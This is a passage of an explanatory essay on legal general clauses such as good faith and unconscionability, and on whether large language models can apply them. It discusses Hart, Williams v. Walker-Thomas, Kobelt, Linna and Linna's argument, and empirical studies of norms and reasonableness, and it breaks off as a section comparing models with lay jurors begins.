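# Whether language models can apply general clauses such as "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" in judicial decisions

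## What general clauses are and how they give judges discretion

A general clause is a legal provision that drafters deliberately word in imprecise, evaluative terms so that courts decide case by case what it requires. Laws that require contracting parties to act in good faith contain general clauses, as do laws against unfair consumer terms. Most modern legal systems have such clauses, and much of their use is in private law, which governs dealings between individuals and companies. Since large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) became widely used at the end of 2022, lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether such a model could apply a general clause as a judge must. Much of the disagreement is about what judges do when they apply a word like "fair", which legal theorists were debating long before these models existed.

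### Vague by accident and vague on purpose

Any word in a statute can turn out to be unclear in some case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example that legal theorists still use, a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart held that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had a "core of settled meaning". Around the core lies a "penumbra" of cases where the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply. Logic can show what follows once somebody has classed roller skates as vehicles, but somebody must first decide whether to class them that way and take responsibility for the decision.

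Legal theorists call this feature open texture. A term has it when neither its meaning nor its earlier use settles whether it applies to certain cases. Even the core may be less secure than the example of the car suggests. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller believed Hart based the core on the ordinary meaning of single words, and that the truck was Fuller's counterexample. A truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet it is hard to believe that the people who wrote the rule had monuments in mind.

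People who draft general clauses want some doubt about how they apply, or at least knowingly accept it, whereas the people who wrote the park rule would presumably have preferred to avoid the doubt about roller skates. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025), legislators use terms such as "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" to delegate discretion to the courts for cases where no specific rule exists or where applying one strictly would produce an unjust result.

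General clauses still have some settled meaning. Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), gives the example of a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate". Everyone can agree in advance that a rate is unfair if it exploits the public's need for a vital service, or if it is so low that nobody would bother to run the business. But these extremes are rare, and the cases people dispute lie between them. Doubtful cases are therefore the norm for "fair", rather than the exception they are for "vehicle".

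Discretion is a judge's freedom to choose between outcomes that a norm leaves open. It is limited by law and carries a duty to give reasons. In Hart's account, a judge who extends a word to a new case makes a choice, but it need not be arbitrary, because the judge can defend the resemblance to earlier cases as legally relevant and close enough. Linna and Linna add that no judge may refuse to decide because the law is unclear, and that the parties, the appeal courts and the public must be able to follow and contest each step of the reasoning.

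### Rules, standards and the reasons for delegating

Legal writers usually discuss general clauses as part of a wider contrast between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers give the law its content before people act or a court does so afterwards, when it judges what somebody has done. This distinction does not depend on how detailed the law is. A single speed limit and a long table of limits by road, vehicle and weather would both be rules.

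When the law is worked out affects who has to do the work. Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for individuals deciding how to act and for adjudicators judging their conduct afterwards. Lawmakers draft a rule once, but people have to interpret a standard every time the question comes up. A rule therefore tends to be worth writing for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, such as driving past a school, and a standard makes more sense where cases are rare or vary a lot.

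Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that legislators delegate because they do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, and so have not decided what they want in the cases they have not imagined. A council that bans vehicles from a park has chosen quiet over cars and buses, but it has not considered whether quiet should also outweigh the pleasure of children with electric toy cars. More careful drafting would not fully solve this problem, because legislators would still have to decide between aims, and people can do that sensibly only when they see the case.

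A legislature can forbid killing by rule and list the exceptions, such as self-defence, because killing is so grave that few surrounding circumstances change anyone's view of it. Carelessness is harder to forbid by rule. The precautions that a surgeon, a lorry driver and a toy manufacturer ought to take have almost nothing in common that a statute could describe, and each precaution requires a sacrifice that may or may not be worthwhile.

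Social norms also change while the wording of a statute stays the same. Most car makers left out seat belts in 1950, but one that did so today would have no serious defence under the same standard of "reasonable care". *Materialisierung, Flexibilisierung, Richterfreiheit* (Auer, 2005), a German study of general clauses, cites the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner's description of them as "learning law", whose indefinite wording lets courts respond to social change without waiting for an amendment.

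General clauses also make evasion harder. Suppose a statute voids every consumer loan with interest above 20 per cent. A lender can charge 19 per cent and add a processing fee. If the legislature bans processing fees, the lender can sell compulsory insurance instead. The more precise a rule is, the easier it is to stay just within it. A court with power to strike out unfair terms can look at the total the borrower pays, whatever the charges are called.

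This discretion makes the law less predictable. Hart observed that under a standard such as reasonable care, people have to comply before any official has defined what compliance means, and they may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they fell short. Kaplow adds that when people can find out what a rule requires with less effort or expense, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content a court has yet to decide.

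Open wording also lets judges apply whatever values they hold, including terrible ones. Anstötz (2023), in *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung*, examines how German courts applied the civil code's clauses on good faith and good morals under National Socialism, and whether those clauses served as gateways for Nazi ideology. Auer, drawing on the work of Bernd Rüthers, notes that even without a written clause, judges of that period had a partly acknowledged power to refuse to apply inherited law that conflicted with Nazi values.

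### Four examples and their wording

Lawyers commonly divide Western legal systems into civil law, which rests on codes, and common law, which judges built up through precedent. General clauses exist in both.

Section 242 of the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, is probably the best-known general clause in the civil law family. It obliges a debtor to perform as good faith ("Treu und Glauben") requires, with regard to common usage. Read literally, it covers only the manner in which a debtor performs, but the courts extended it. After the hyperinflation of the early 1920s, debtors could pay off old debts in worthless paper marks, and the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, relied on good faith to revalue what they owed. Auer dates section 242's status as a general clause from those rulings, not from the code's enactment. By contrast, section 226, which forbids people to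 exercise a right purely to harm someone else, was drafted as a general clause but never came to matter much. The drafters' intention is therefore a good first test of what counts as a general clause, but what courts do with the wording can override it.

The European Union put a similar idea into consumer law in 1993. Article 3(1) of Directive 93/13/EEC applies to contract terms that were not individually negotiated, which in practice are mostly the seller's standard terms. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a "significant imbalance" between the two sides' contractual rights and duties that harms the consumer. Whether the parties negotiated a term is a fairly factual question, but the court has to judge what good faith requires and whether an imbalance is significant. Under Article 4(1), the court considers the nature of the goods or services and all the circumstances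 in which the parties concluded the contract.

In the United States, section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly all the states have adopted, applies to contracts for the sale of goods. A court that finds a contract or clause "to have been unconscionable at the time it was made" may refuse to enforce the contract, enforce the rest without the offending clause, or limit the clause's application so "as to avoid any unconscionable result". The Code does not define "unconscionable". The court must decide whether a clause is unconscionable and, if it is, which of these three remedies to apply.

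Common-law judges developed the standard of reasonable care in negligence, the law of accidental injury, and it mostly has no statutory basis. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, describes a negligent person as one who "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances". Jaeger (2025) points out in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* that a jury typically makes this decision in American courts. This is one reason researchers have studied how lay people use the word "reasonable".

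### One word at work: Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture

The D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965), a staple of American contracts courses, shows what a judge has to add to a general clause to apply it. Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods in instalments from a furniture store in Washington, D.C. The printed contract presented each sale as a lease. She paid monthly "rent", the store kept title until her payments equalled the item's stated value, and if she missed a payment, the store could take the item back.

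The trouble came from a further provision, under which the store credited each payment "pro rata" across everything she still owed money on. If a customer owes $10 on a bed and $90 on a radio and pays $10, $1 goes to the bed and $9 to the radio, leaving $9 and $81. Both balances therefore reach zero at the same time, and if she buys something else before then, the bed goes on securing the debt. In effect, a customer who kept buying owned nothing outright until she had paid for everything.

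On April 17, 1962 Williams bought a stereo for $514.95. She had $164 left to pay on her earlier purchases. Over the years she had bought about $1,800 worth of goods and paid about $1,400. Soon afterwards she defaulted, and the store sued to recover everything she had bought since December 1957. (The court heard her case together with that of another customer, William Thorne, who had defaulted after buying $391.10 worth of furniture and lamps.)

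The store won in the trial court and again in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals. The appeals judges strongly condemned the store's conduct, noting that the back of the stereo contract listed the name of Williams's social worker and Williams's government stipend of $218 a month, on which she was supporting herself and seven children. But they were looking for a rule, in the sense used above, and found no District statute or precedent that allowed them to void the contracts on grounds of public policy. They said they could have helped her under neighbouring Maryland's statute on retail instalment sales, and suggested that Congress pass a similar one.

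On appeal, Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract under the common law. Congress had recently enacted section 2-302 for the District, too late to govern these contracts, but Wright treated it as persuasive authority for the same principle.

That established that the power existed but left largely open when a court should use it. The word "unconscionable" does not determine whether a judge should look at how the parties made the bargain, at what it provides, or at both. Nor does it determine whose sense of what is outrageous counts, or whether it matters that the buyer was poor and the seller knew it.

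Wright answered some of this. Unconscionability, he wrote, generally includes an absence of meaningful choice for one party together with terms unreasonably favourable to the other. On choice, he made these facts relevant:

- whether one side had grossly more bargaining power;
- whether each party, given their education or lack of it, had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms;
- whether the seller had buried important terms in fine print or used deceptive sales practices.

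People who sign without reading normally bear the risk of a one-sided deal. Wright thought this rule should not apply when somebody who has hardly any real choice, and barely knows what the contract says, agrees to terms that are commercially unreasonable. He wanted the judge to consider the terms in light of the circumstances when the parties made the contract, including the needs of the trade. His final test, borrowed from the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin, was whether the terms were "so extreme as to appear unconscionable" by the morals and commercial habits of the time and place. Wright conceded that the test "is not simple, nor can it be mechanically applied".

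Wright explained "unconscionable" with several other evaluative words, including "meaningful" choice, "gross" inequality and "reasonable" opportunity. Corbin's formula even contains the word "unconscionable" itself. This was still some progress, because a trial judge in Washington now knew to take evidence about schooling, print size, sales talk and the customs of the furniture trade, and a lawyer knew what to argue about.

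The D.C. Circuit sent the cases back to the trial court to find the facts and weigh whether Williams's contract was unconscionable. The lower courts had made no findings on that question because they believed they lacked the power to refuse enforcement, and the D.C. Circuit considered the record too thin to decide it on appeal.

Judge Danaher, the only dissenter, accepted the same facts. He thought that Williams "seems to have known precisely where she stood". He wrote that one person's luxury may be another's necessity, that many people on relief need credit, and that shops taking big risks on them will set prices to match. He also worried that the ruling might disturb thousands of instalment deals. He and Wright disagreed about which features of a poor woman's purchase of a stereo should count, and for how much, but seemingly not about the dictionary meaning of "unconscionable".

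### Concretisation, and why it does not finish

A general clause becomes more specific as courts apply it. Each decision adds a little detail, and after some decades a lawyer who wants to know what good faith requires will look at the cases before the code. German lawyers call this process concretisation. Auer quotes the Austrian jurist Franz Bydlinski, who describes the goal as deriving a more concrete rule from the general norm and other well-established propositions. The judge can then decide the case by subsumption, that is, simply by placing the facts under that rule.

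Writers have long disagreed about where the additional propositions should come from. Some German writers draw them from prevailing social morality, which lies outside the law, but most now look to the law itself, above all the constitution. Others think that the clause authorises the judge's own evaluation. The choice affects the reasons a court gives even where the result is the same. If a bank obtains a ruinous guarantee from someone who did not understand it, one judge could refuse enforcement because exploiting a weaker party offends common morality, and another because the constitution protects the guarantor's economic self-determination.

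Concretisation often produces case groups. German courts and commentators have sorted decisions under section 242 into typical situations, such as a party contradicting their own earlier conduct, or a creditor waiting so long to assert a right that the debtor may rely on the creditor not asserting it. A group can become settled enough for the legislature to codify it. In 2002, for example, Germany codified in section 313 the doctrine that allows a court to adjust a contract when its underlying basis collapses.

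Elsewhere the content accumulates as a list of factors. The EU directive has an annex of terms that may be unfair, which it describes as indicative and non-exhaustive. In American negligence law the most famous list is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge. Failing to take a precaution is unreasonable when

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the increase in the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the cost of the harm if it happens. If a $200 railing would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 injury, then $P \times L$ is $500, and leaving the railing out is unreasonable.

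Courts and scholars have never agreed that the formula defines "reasonable", so a judge who applies it takes a side in that dispute, even though the formula seems to turn the standard into a rule. Jaeger contrasts it with rival theories derived from Kant, which hold that people act unreasonably when they impose a significant risk on others without consent. On the strictest of these theories, $B$ is irrelevant, so it makes no difference how expensive the railing would have been.

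*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) follows the philosopher John Horty in explaining more formally why past decisions leave some new cases unsettled. It uses Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. On Horty's account, a precedent ranks reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it has a motor and is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and that these reasons outweigh its recreational use. A later court must then prohibit a motorised scooter that is just as dangerously fast, but must allow a child's tricycle, because recreational use is the only reason that applies to it. The ranking does not settle whether to admit an ambulance, because no earlier case has weighed an emergency against other reasons. The court may decide either way, and its decision becomes part of the ranking for the next case.

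Heydari and Leowald conclude that as precedents multiply, fewer cases remain open. That is plausible for reasons that courts have already ranked. It is less convincing for general clauses, because new reasons keep arising (legislators chose the open wording because they could not list them) and old rankings become outdated. A footnote in *Williams* quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, who observed in 1901 that courts were "less and less disposed to interfere" with the contracts people chose to make. Holmes limited the remark to parties on an equal footing, and by 1965 the D.C. Circuit was focusing on that limit.

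The clause stays in force alongside its case groups, so a court may find a term unfair although it resembles nothing on the list, or uphold one that resembles several entries. Auer goes further and doubts that any method could ever complete concretisation, because courts use the clauses to work out conflicts that private law has no agreed way of resolving: self-reliance against regard for others, certainty against justice in the single case, and the judge's obedience to the legislature against the judge's freedom. Even lawyers who reject that explanation can accept that concretisation makes easy cases easier but only changes where the hard ones arise.

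### Language models, retrieval and agentic designs

A language model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it further to follow instructions and, in recent models, to work through a problem at length before answering. Whatever it has learned about law is stored in billions of numerical settings, not in a library that anyone could look through. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

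In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of statutes, judgments or commentary for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. This makes invented citations less common but does not eliminate them. Linna and Linna note that the usual search methods find texts that are similar in meaning, which is a weakness for case law because two similar cases can still differ on the one fact that a lawyer would consider decisive.

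In an agentic design, one or more models split a task into steps or roles, use tools such as search, and pass on their results. One agent might identify the applicable law, another gather precedents and a third check the draft for errors. Alternatively, two agents might argue for the claimant and the defendant while a third plays the judge. An error by one agent can spread through the rest of the system. Linna and Linna argue that neither retrieval nor agents can enable a model to apply a general clause, because reference material does not exist for every context and the meaning of a word like "reasonable" does not break down into well-defined factors.

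## The argument that models lack what general clauses require

The claim that neither retrieval nor agents can help comes at the end of a longer argument. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, the first version of their paper, compress it into a single paragraph. It has four premises:

1. Applying a general clause takes an understanding of social norms, ethics and common sense.
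2. This knowledge is "not explicitly codified".
3. Better retrieval cannot supply it, because reference material for general clauses does not exist in every context.
4. Agentic designs cannot supply it either, because nobody can break the definition of an open-textured term down into well-defined factors.

They conclude that general clauses are "the antithesis of what LLMs do well".

Eljas Linna, of Tampere University, wrote mainly about the AI techniques, and Tuula Linna, of the University of Helsinki, mainly about judging. They aimed to set out what a court should demand of an AI system. They argue from legal analysis, without an experiment, and describe the study as "purely theoretical and analytical". In the peer-reviewed version of 2026, Linna and Linna still find that the available techniques fail on tasks that require discretion and justifiable reasoning, although they expect future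 systems to do better. Legal analysis can show what judging demands, but the last three premises are all partly about what models can do, which it cannot show.

The argument also has a gap. According to premises 3 and 4, two additions to a model cannot supply the missing knowledge, which matters only if the model lacks that knowledge. Only premise 2 supports the claim that it does, so most of the argument depends on premise 2.

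Premise 1 is the least controversial of the four. The test in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas* refers to the morals and commercial habits of the time and place, and no judge could apply it without knowing something about them. German writers who draw the content of good faith from the constitution would presumably require less social knowledge and more constitutional law. The premise would be weakened if a program that used only statutes and precedents, with no knowledge of ordinary life, decided new cases as well as judges do. It would gain support if such a program made mistakes mainly where the outcome depended on a social fact, such as whether shoppers read the back of a form. The word "understanding" complicates the premise because some philosophers would deny that a model understands anything, however well it performed, and no experiment on court cases could settle that dispute.

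### What "not codified" can mean

If "not codified" means that no statute or official source states the norms, premise 2 is true but gives little reason to think that language models lack what general clauses require. Developers train them on novels, forum arguments and court judgments as well as statutes, and in much of this text people approve or disapprove of what others did. Arbel, a law professor, suggests in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) that the patterns behind lay judgments are as hard to put into words as how to tie a shoelace, but unusually accessible to a system trained on so much human language.

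Premise 2 counts more strongly against models if it means that the norms are not written down anywhere, even indirectly. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations (crying on a bus, laughing at a job interview) and had 555 Americans rate how appropriate some of the 555 combinations were, from 0 to 9. They asked models to estimate the average rating for each combination. In May 2025, GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 people. That August, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 96 per cent of them.

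The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to predict an average while the people gave their own ratings. If someone thinks it is fine to sing on a bus and most people disagree, the scoring counts the difference as an error, even though that person was not asked what others think. Strimling and colleagues reply that people giving such ratings are mostly reporting a norm they believe they share. Even allowing for this advantage, it is hard to see how the models could have done so well if text contained little information about unwritten norms.

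GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, against a human average of 6.43, perhaps because people thought of hymns and scripture while the model's answer reflected reading as a private pastime. The four models tended to err in the same direction.

Results are much worse across cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of about 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at about half their measured size or less. Their estimates of which societies were stricter correlated weakly with the survey, averaging between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. None of the four reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether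 the question was in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

The models did better on norms about kissing and flirting than on norms about talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people write more openly about how cultures differ over vulgar behaviour. If so, a modest version of premise 2 is right, and models are less accurate about norms that people seldom discuss in writing. The evidence is limited because about 70 per cent of survey respondents were students, the three newer models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and etiquette differs from contract law. Still, a model that underestimates how much societies differ is a worrying source for what good faith requires in a particular place.

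In its strongest sense, "not codified" means that no set of rules, however long, could capture the norms. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) builds on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that no rule of any kind can, even in principle, be stated so that nobody can misinterpret it. *Metis AI* (2026) extends this idea to vague norms such as "reasonable progress" under a research grant. On this account, a community's continuing practice, not the wording, settles what the norm means in a new case.

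If this is correct, a programmer cannot write out "fair" as a list of instructions. The objection is weaker against a language model, which learns how the word is used from many examples, as people partly do. But text records past practice, and in a really new case the community may not yet have a practice for the model to learn.

If premise 2 is true, models should therefore do worse at applying a norm the less people have written about it. A good test would use a small trade whose members follow customs they rarely write about. If a model judged fair dealing in that trade as accurately as in online shopping, the premise would look wrong.

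### Where there is something to retrieve

Premise 3 is true as worded, but "in every context" makes it weak, because it shows only that retrieval will fail in some contexts, which nobody disputes. Where courts have established how a clause applies to particular types of case, as with the German case groups on good faith, a search program has plenty of material to find. Linna and Linna themselves write that models do best with abundant reference material, and they recommend partial automation for small consumer claims about defective goods, where the facts are repetitive and the case law is extensive. Many disputes about standard contract terms are similar, even though a general clause governs them. For example, a court that has seen two hundred automatic-renewal clauses in gym contracts does not have to work out from scratch whether the next one is fair.

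The premise is strongest for cases unlike any earlier one. However, a human judge has no reference material for those cases either, and still has to decide them. The lack of material counts against the model only if the judge has another source of knowledge that the model does not have, so the argument again depends on premise 2.

Courts can also put unwritten norms into the written record by hearing evidence. *Unconscionable contract or clause*, the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' annotated version of section 2-302, requires the court to give the parties a reasonable chance to present evidence of a contract's commercial setting, purpose and effect.

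*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Lindsay Kobelt* (2019), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a man who ran a general store in Mintabie, South Australia, and sold food, fuel and second-hand cars on a form of credit called book-up. Almost all his customers were Anangu, Aboriginal people who mostly lived in two remote communities. According to ASIC (2019), the financial regulator that sued him, he took customers' debit cards and PINs and withdrew all or nearly all of their money around the day it arrived.

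Whether the arrangement was unconscionable depended partly on how the Anangu handled money and obligation. Very few outsiders would know that, and probably no judge did. ASIC called an anthropologist who, according to *Hobson's choice*, by the law firm JWS, described cultural practices that explained why customers had "chosen" the arrangement. A model with the case file would have had this information too, though it might still have weighed the evidence wrongly.

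Researchers could test premise 3 by giving the same model two sets of disputes, one from areas with extensive case law and one from areas with almost none, both with and without retrieved documents. If the premise is true, retrieval should clearly improve the model's answers on the first set and make little difference on the second. No improvement on either set would be harder to interpret, because the search might have been poor or the model's training might already have covered the cases.

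### Factor lists without weights

Lawyers do break general clauses down into factors. In a 1976 telephone company case, the Kansas Supreme Court listed ten factors that help decide whether a contract clause is unconscionable, including an excessive price, incomprehensible language, disadvantageous terms in fine print and unequal bargaining power. A federal court considering the same question in 1983 used nine. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes prints a comment with the state's section on unconscionability that divides the ten into procedural unconscionability (unfairness in the bargaining) and substantive unconscionability (unfairness in the terms), and adds that courts generally require some of each.

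So premise 4 is false if it means that no factors exist, but much more plausible if it means that the factors are not well defined. Like the test in *Williams*, the Kansas list relies on further evaluative words, such as "significantly excessive" and "unsophisticated". The official comment to section 2-302, which the D.C. Council publishes with the District's code, also relies on such words. Its "basic test" is whether the clauses are "so one-sided as to be unconscionable".

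The lists do not say how much each factor counts. Suppose a judge scored the unfairness of the bargaining at 8 out of 10 and the unfairness of the terms at 3. With equal weights the contract averages 5.5. If the terms count double, it averages about 4.7. A judge who drew the line at 5 would strike the contract down on the first weighting and uphold it on the second, and nothing in the Kansas comment identifies the right weighting or the right line. (Judges do not really score contracts like this, which makes the problem worse.)

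The lists are also open-ended. The Australian provision on financial services, in ComLaw's *Competition and Consumer Legislation Amendment Act 2011* (2011), introduces its factors with "Without limiting the matters to which the court may have regard", so a court that considers every listed factor may still miss a decisive factor that is not listed.

In *Kobelt* the judges disagreed even about whether some facts counted for or against a finding of unconscionability. The trial judge found the book-up system unconscionable. The Full Federal Court unanimously disagreed (University of Melbourne's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt*), and the High Court upheld the Full Court's decision by four votes to three. Of the eleven judges, four thought the system unconscionable and seven did not, although they all had the same statute and largely the same facts.

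Justice Edelman, one of the High Court dissenters, returned to the disagreement when the High Court of Australia decided *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The blog post *Birds and unconscionability* (2024) reproduces the passage. He wrote that the dissenters had seen the exploitation of customers who could not read or count, while the majority had seen, among other things, "a convenient way of managing money". He was discussing a similar list of factors in the Australian Consumer Law, which he thought neither codifies the underlying values nor resolves such difficulties. He also repeated the complaint that "unconscionable" is about as useful to a lawyer as "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist.

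This supports what premise 4 claims about law. Its conclusion about agentic designs follows less easily, because a designer could have several agents each read the whole case and argue about it, instead of giving each agent one factor. To test the narrower claim about designs that do separate the factors, researchers could take cases on which judges disagreed and compare a system that scores each factor and adds up the scores with a single model that reads the whole file. If the factor-by-factor system did just as well, premise 4 would be much weaker. If the two systems agreed on the separate factors but kept reaching different results, the problem would be in the weighing, as the premise implies.

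### The techniques that Linna and Linna recommend

Linna and Linna call general clauses the antithesis of what models do well, but they offer three of the available techniques as partial help. They discuss fine-tuning and tree-of-thoughts prompting in the text, and add multi-agent debate in a table in the revised paper.

| Technique | How it might help with a general clause | Limits they name |
|---|---|---|
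| Fine-tuning: further training on legal texts | The model learns the structure and typical language of such cases | Law often has no single authoritative answer; good data is necessary; the model can lose other abilities |
| Tree-of-thoughts prompting: the model explores several lines of reasoning and combines them | It maps the arguments for and against different readings | It helps only if reasoning alone can reach the answer |
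| Multi-agent debate: several agents argue with one another | It brings out competing readings of the term | Debates can be unstable, and the agents may converge on an error |

They write that splitting a task into a sequence of smaller prompts fails when a judge has to weigh the factors together. They also rule out asking a model to check its answer against the source material, because this does not help when the sources leave the matter to judgment.

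The recommendation of debate seems to conflict with premise 4, since a debate between agents is an agentic design. The best way to reconcile them is probably to read premise 4 as an objection to dividing the clause into parts, which would not apply to a debate in which each agent can argue about the whole case. The only benefit listed for debate in the table is that it exposes competing readings. Somebody still has to choose between those readings, and Linna and Linna doubt that a model can. This fits their suggestion that in complex matters AI should serve as a "sparring partner" for human experts. On this reading, though, they have shown only that one kind of agentic design is unsuitable, whereas premise 4 covers all of them.

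The models that Strimling and colleagues tested tended to make the same mistakes about everyday norms. If agents all misjudge the same norm, such as whether it is appropriate to read in church, a debate between them is unlikely to reveal the error, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

Tree-of-thoughts prompting works, by its proponents' own account, only where reasoning alone can reach the answer. But if premises 1 and 2 are right, the model lacks knowledge of social norms, which reasoning cannot produce. The technique can therefore help with general clauses only if the model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and that seems inconsistent with premise 2.

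The table also includes two proposed measures of success for general clauses, which are how accurately a system ties its claims to sources and how many of its claims have a source at all. These are odd choices if sources are often missing in this area, as premise 3 claims. A model could also score well on both measures by supporting every sentence of an opinion with a genuine precedent, even if it weighed the precedents badly.

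### Matching, deciding and explaining

Linna and Linna mostly treat applying a general clause as one ability. The evidence about models is easier to interpret if that ability is divided into three: matching the usual answer, deciding a new case well, and giving the reasons that actually led to the decision. A model might do well on one and badly on another.

Matching is the easiest to measure. Researchers choose a reference answer, such as the average view in a survey or the outcome a court recorded, and count how often the model agrees with it. The results on American social norms are of this kind, and they are strong evidence that a model has absorbed what people usually think, but the usual view can be wrong. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi, an earlier model that judged the morality of everyday actions, reports critics' objection that the average of moral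 judgments "is not inherently correct". The law takes a similar position on negligence. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, which Arbel quotes, Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure".

When a model decides a new case, there is no reference answer to check its decision against. Researchers can wait for a court to rule and compare the two decisions, but the comparison may prove little. If one judge in the High Court majority in *Kobelt* had voted the other way, a model decision that matched the majority's would have counted as wrong instead of right. It might be fairer to ask experienced judges, without telling them who wrote the decision, whether a competent court could have reached it. Researchers can also check whether the result stays the same when they change something that should not matter,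 such as the order of the facts. James Grimmelmann, Ben Sobel and David Stein argue that models' legal interpretations are brittle and arbitrary in this way, in an article that Grimmelmann introduces in The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025).

Linna and Linna set a demanding standard for giving reasons. They ask whether a model can make justified legal choices and also express the chain of reasoning, showing how it weighed the arguments and counterarguments. An opinion can be well argued and still have little to do with what produced the result, so a reader can easily mistake a model's fluent writing for proof that it meets this standard.

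Researchers can test this by changing the facts. Suppose a model strikes down a furniture store's contract and cites the fine print as the decisive reason. Researchers can put the same terms in large, plain type and ask again. If the model still strikes down the contract, but upholds it when they change only the buyer's name, the fine print did not decide the case. Nobody can do this properly with a human judge, who would remember the first version. A model can start each session with no memory of the last, as Arbel points out, so researchers can repeat the experiment thousands of times.

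## Comparisons with how lay people judge what is reasonable

"Reasonable" is a good word for testing whether models can match the usual answer, because researchers had measured how ordinary people use it before anyone asked language models the same questions.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

Legal theorists disagree about whether "reasonable" is a statistical or a normative term. Reasonable care is the care people commonly take on the statistical reading, and the care they ought to take on the normative one.

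In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia tested whether people use "reasonable" to mean what is average or what is ideal. He took 20 quantities from an earlier study of what people consider normal, such as the calories someone eats in a day, and asked 48 people for the reasonable amount of each. He compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and ideal amounts. For 17 of the 20 quantities, the mean "reasonable" answer fell between the average and ideal estimates. He found the same pattern when he asked people to imagine deciding in a legal setting, and again with 13 quantities that courts have to judge. For example, people put the average period for returning a product at four weeks, the ideal at six and the legally reasonable period at five. Tobia concludes that the concept of reasonableness is partly statistical and partly normative.

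*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) examined which facts change people's verdicts. Participants played jurors in short invented lawsuits. In one, the plaintiff was burned in a road accident because a haulage company had not bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides. The reinforced trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000. Some participants read that they cost $25,000 more than ordinary trucks, and others read that they cost $75,000 more. Under the Hand formula, the company was negligent only in the first version. Jaeger also varied whether 10 or 90 per cent of companies in that position would have bought the reinforced trucks.

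Jaeger combined each verdict with the juror's confidence in it to make a negligence rating that ran up to 21. In the first experiment, with 99 people, the mean rating was 10.3 when few others would have taken the precaution and 15.3 when most would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could easily have been chance. In case the gap in costs had been too small to notice, Jaeger made it far larger in a second experiment with 111 people. The mean ratings were 13.5 when the precaution was worth its cost and 13.7 when it was not.

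Across his four experiments, people found the defendant negligent in 77.3 per cent of cases where 90 per cent of others would have avoided the accident, and in 50.5 per cent of cases where only 10 per cent would have. For cost, which he varied only in the first two experiments, the figures were 66.5 and 63.3 per cent.

The 50.5 per cent figure means that about half the verdicts went against defendants who had behaved like nearly everyone else. In the first experiment, 42 per cent of participants found negligence even when the precaution was both uncommon and not worth its cost. Two further experiments looked for a tipping point, a share of careful people above which jurors start to blame those who are less careful. Instead, blame seemed to rise fairly steadily with that share. Jaeger therefore claims only that the lay standard is partly empirical.

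### Three human studies repeated with models

Arbel repeated Jaeger's first experiment and two other published studies with language models, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He used eight models that were current in 2025: GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Max and Mistral Medium. (Only seven took part in the negligence study.)

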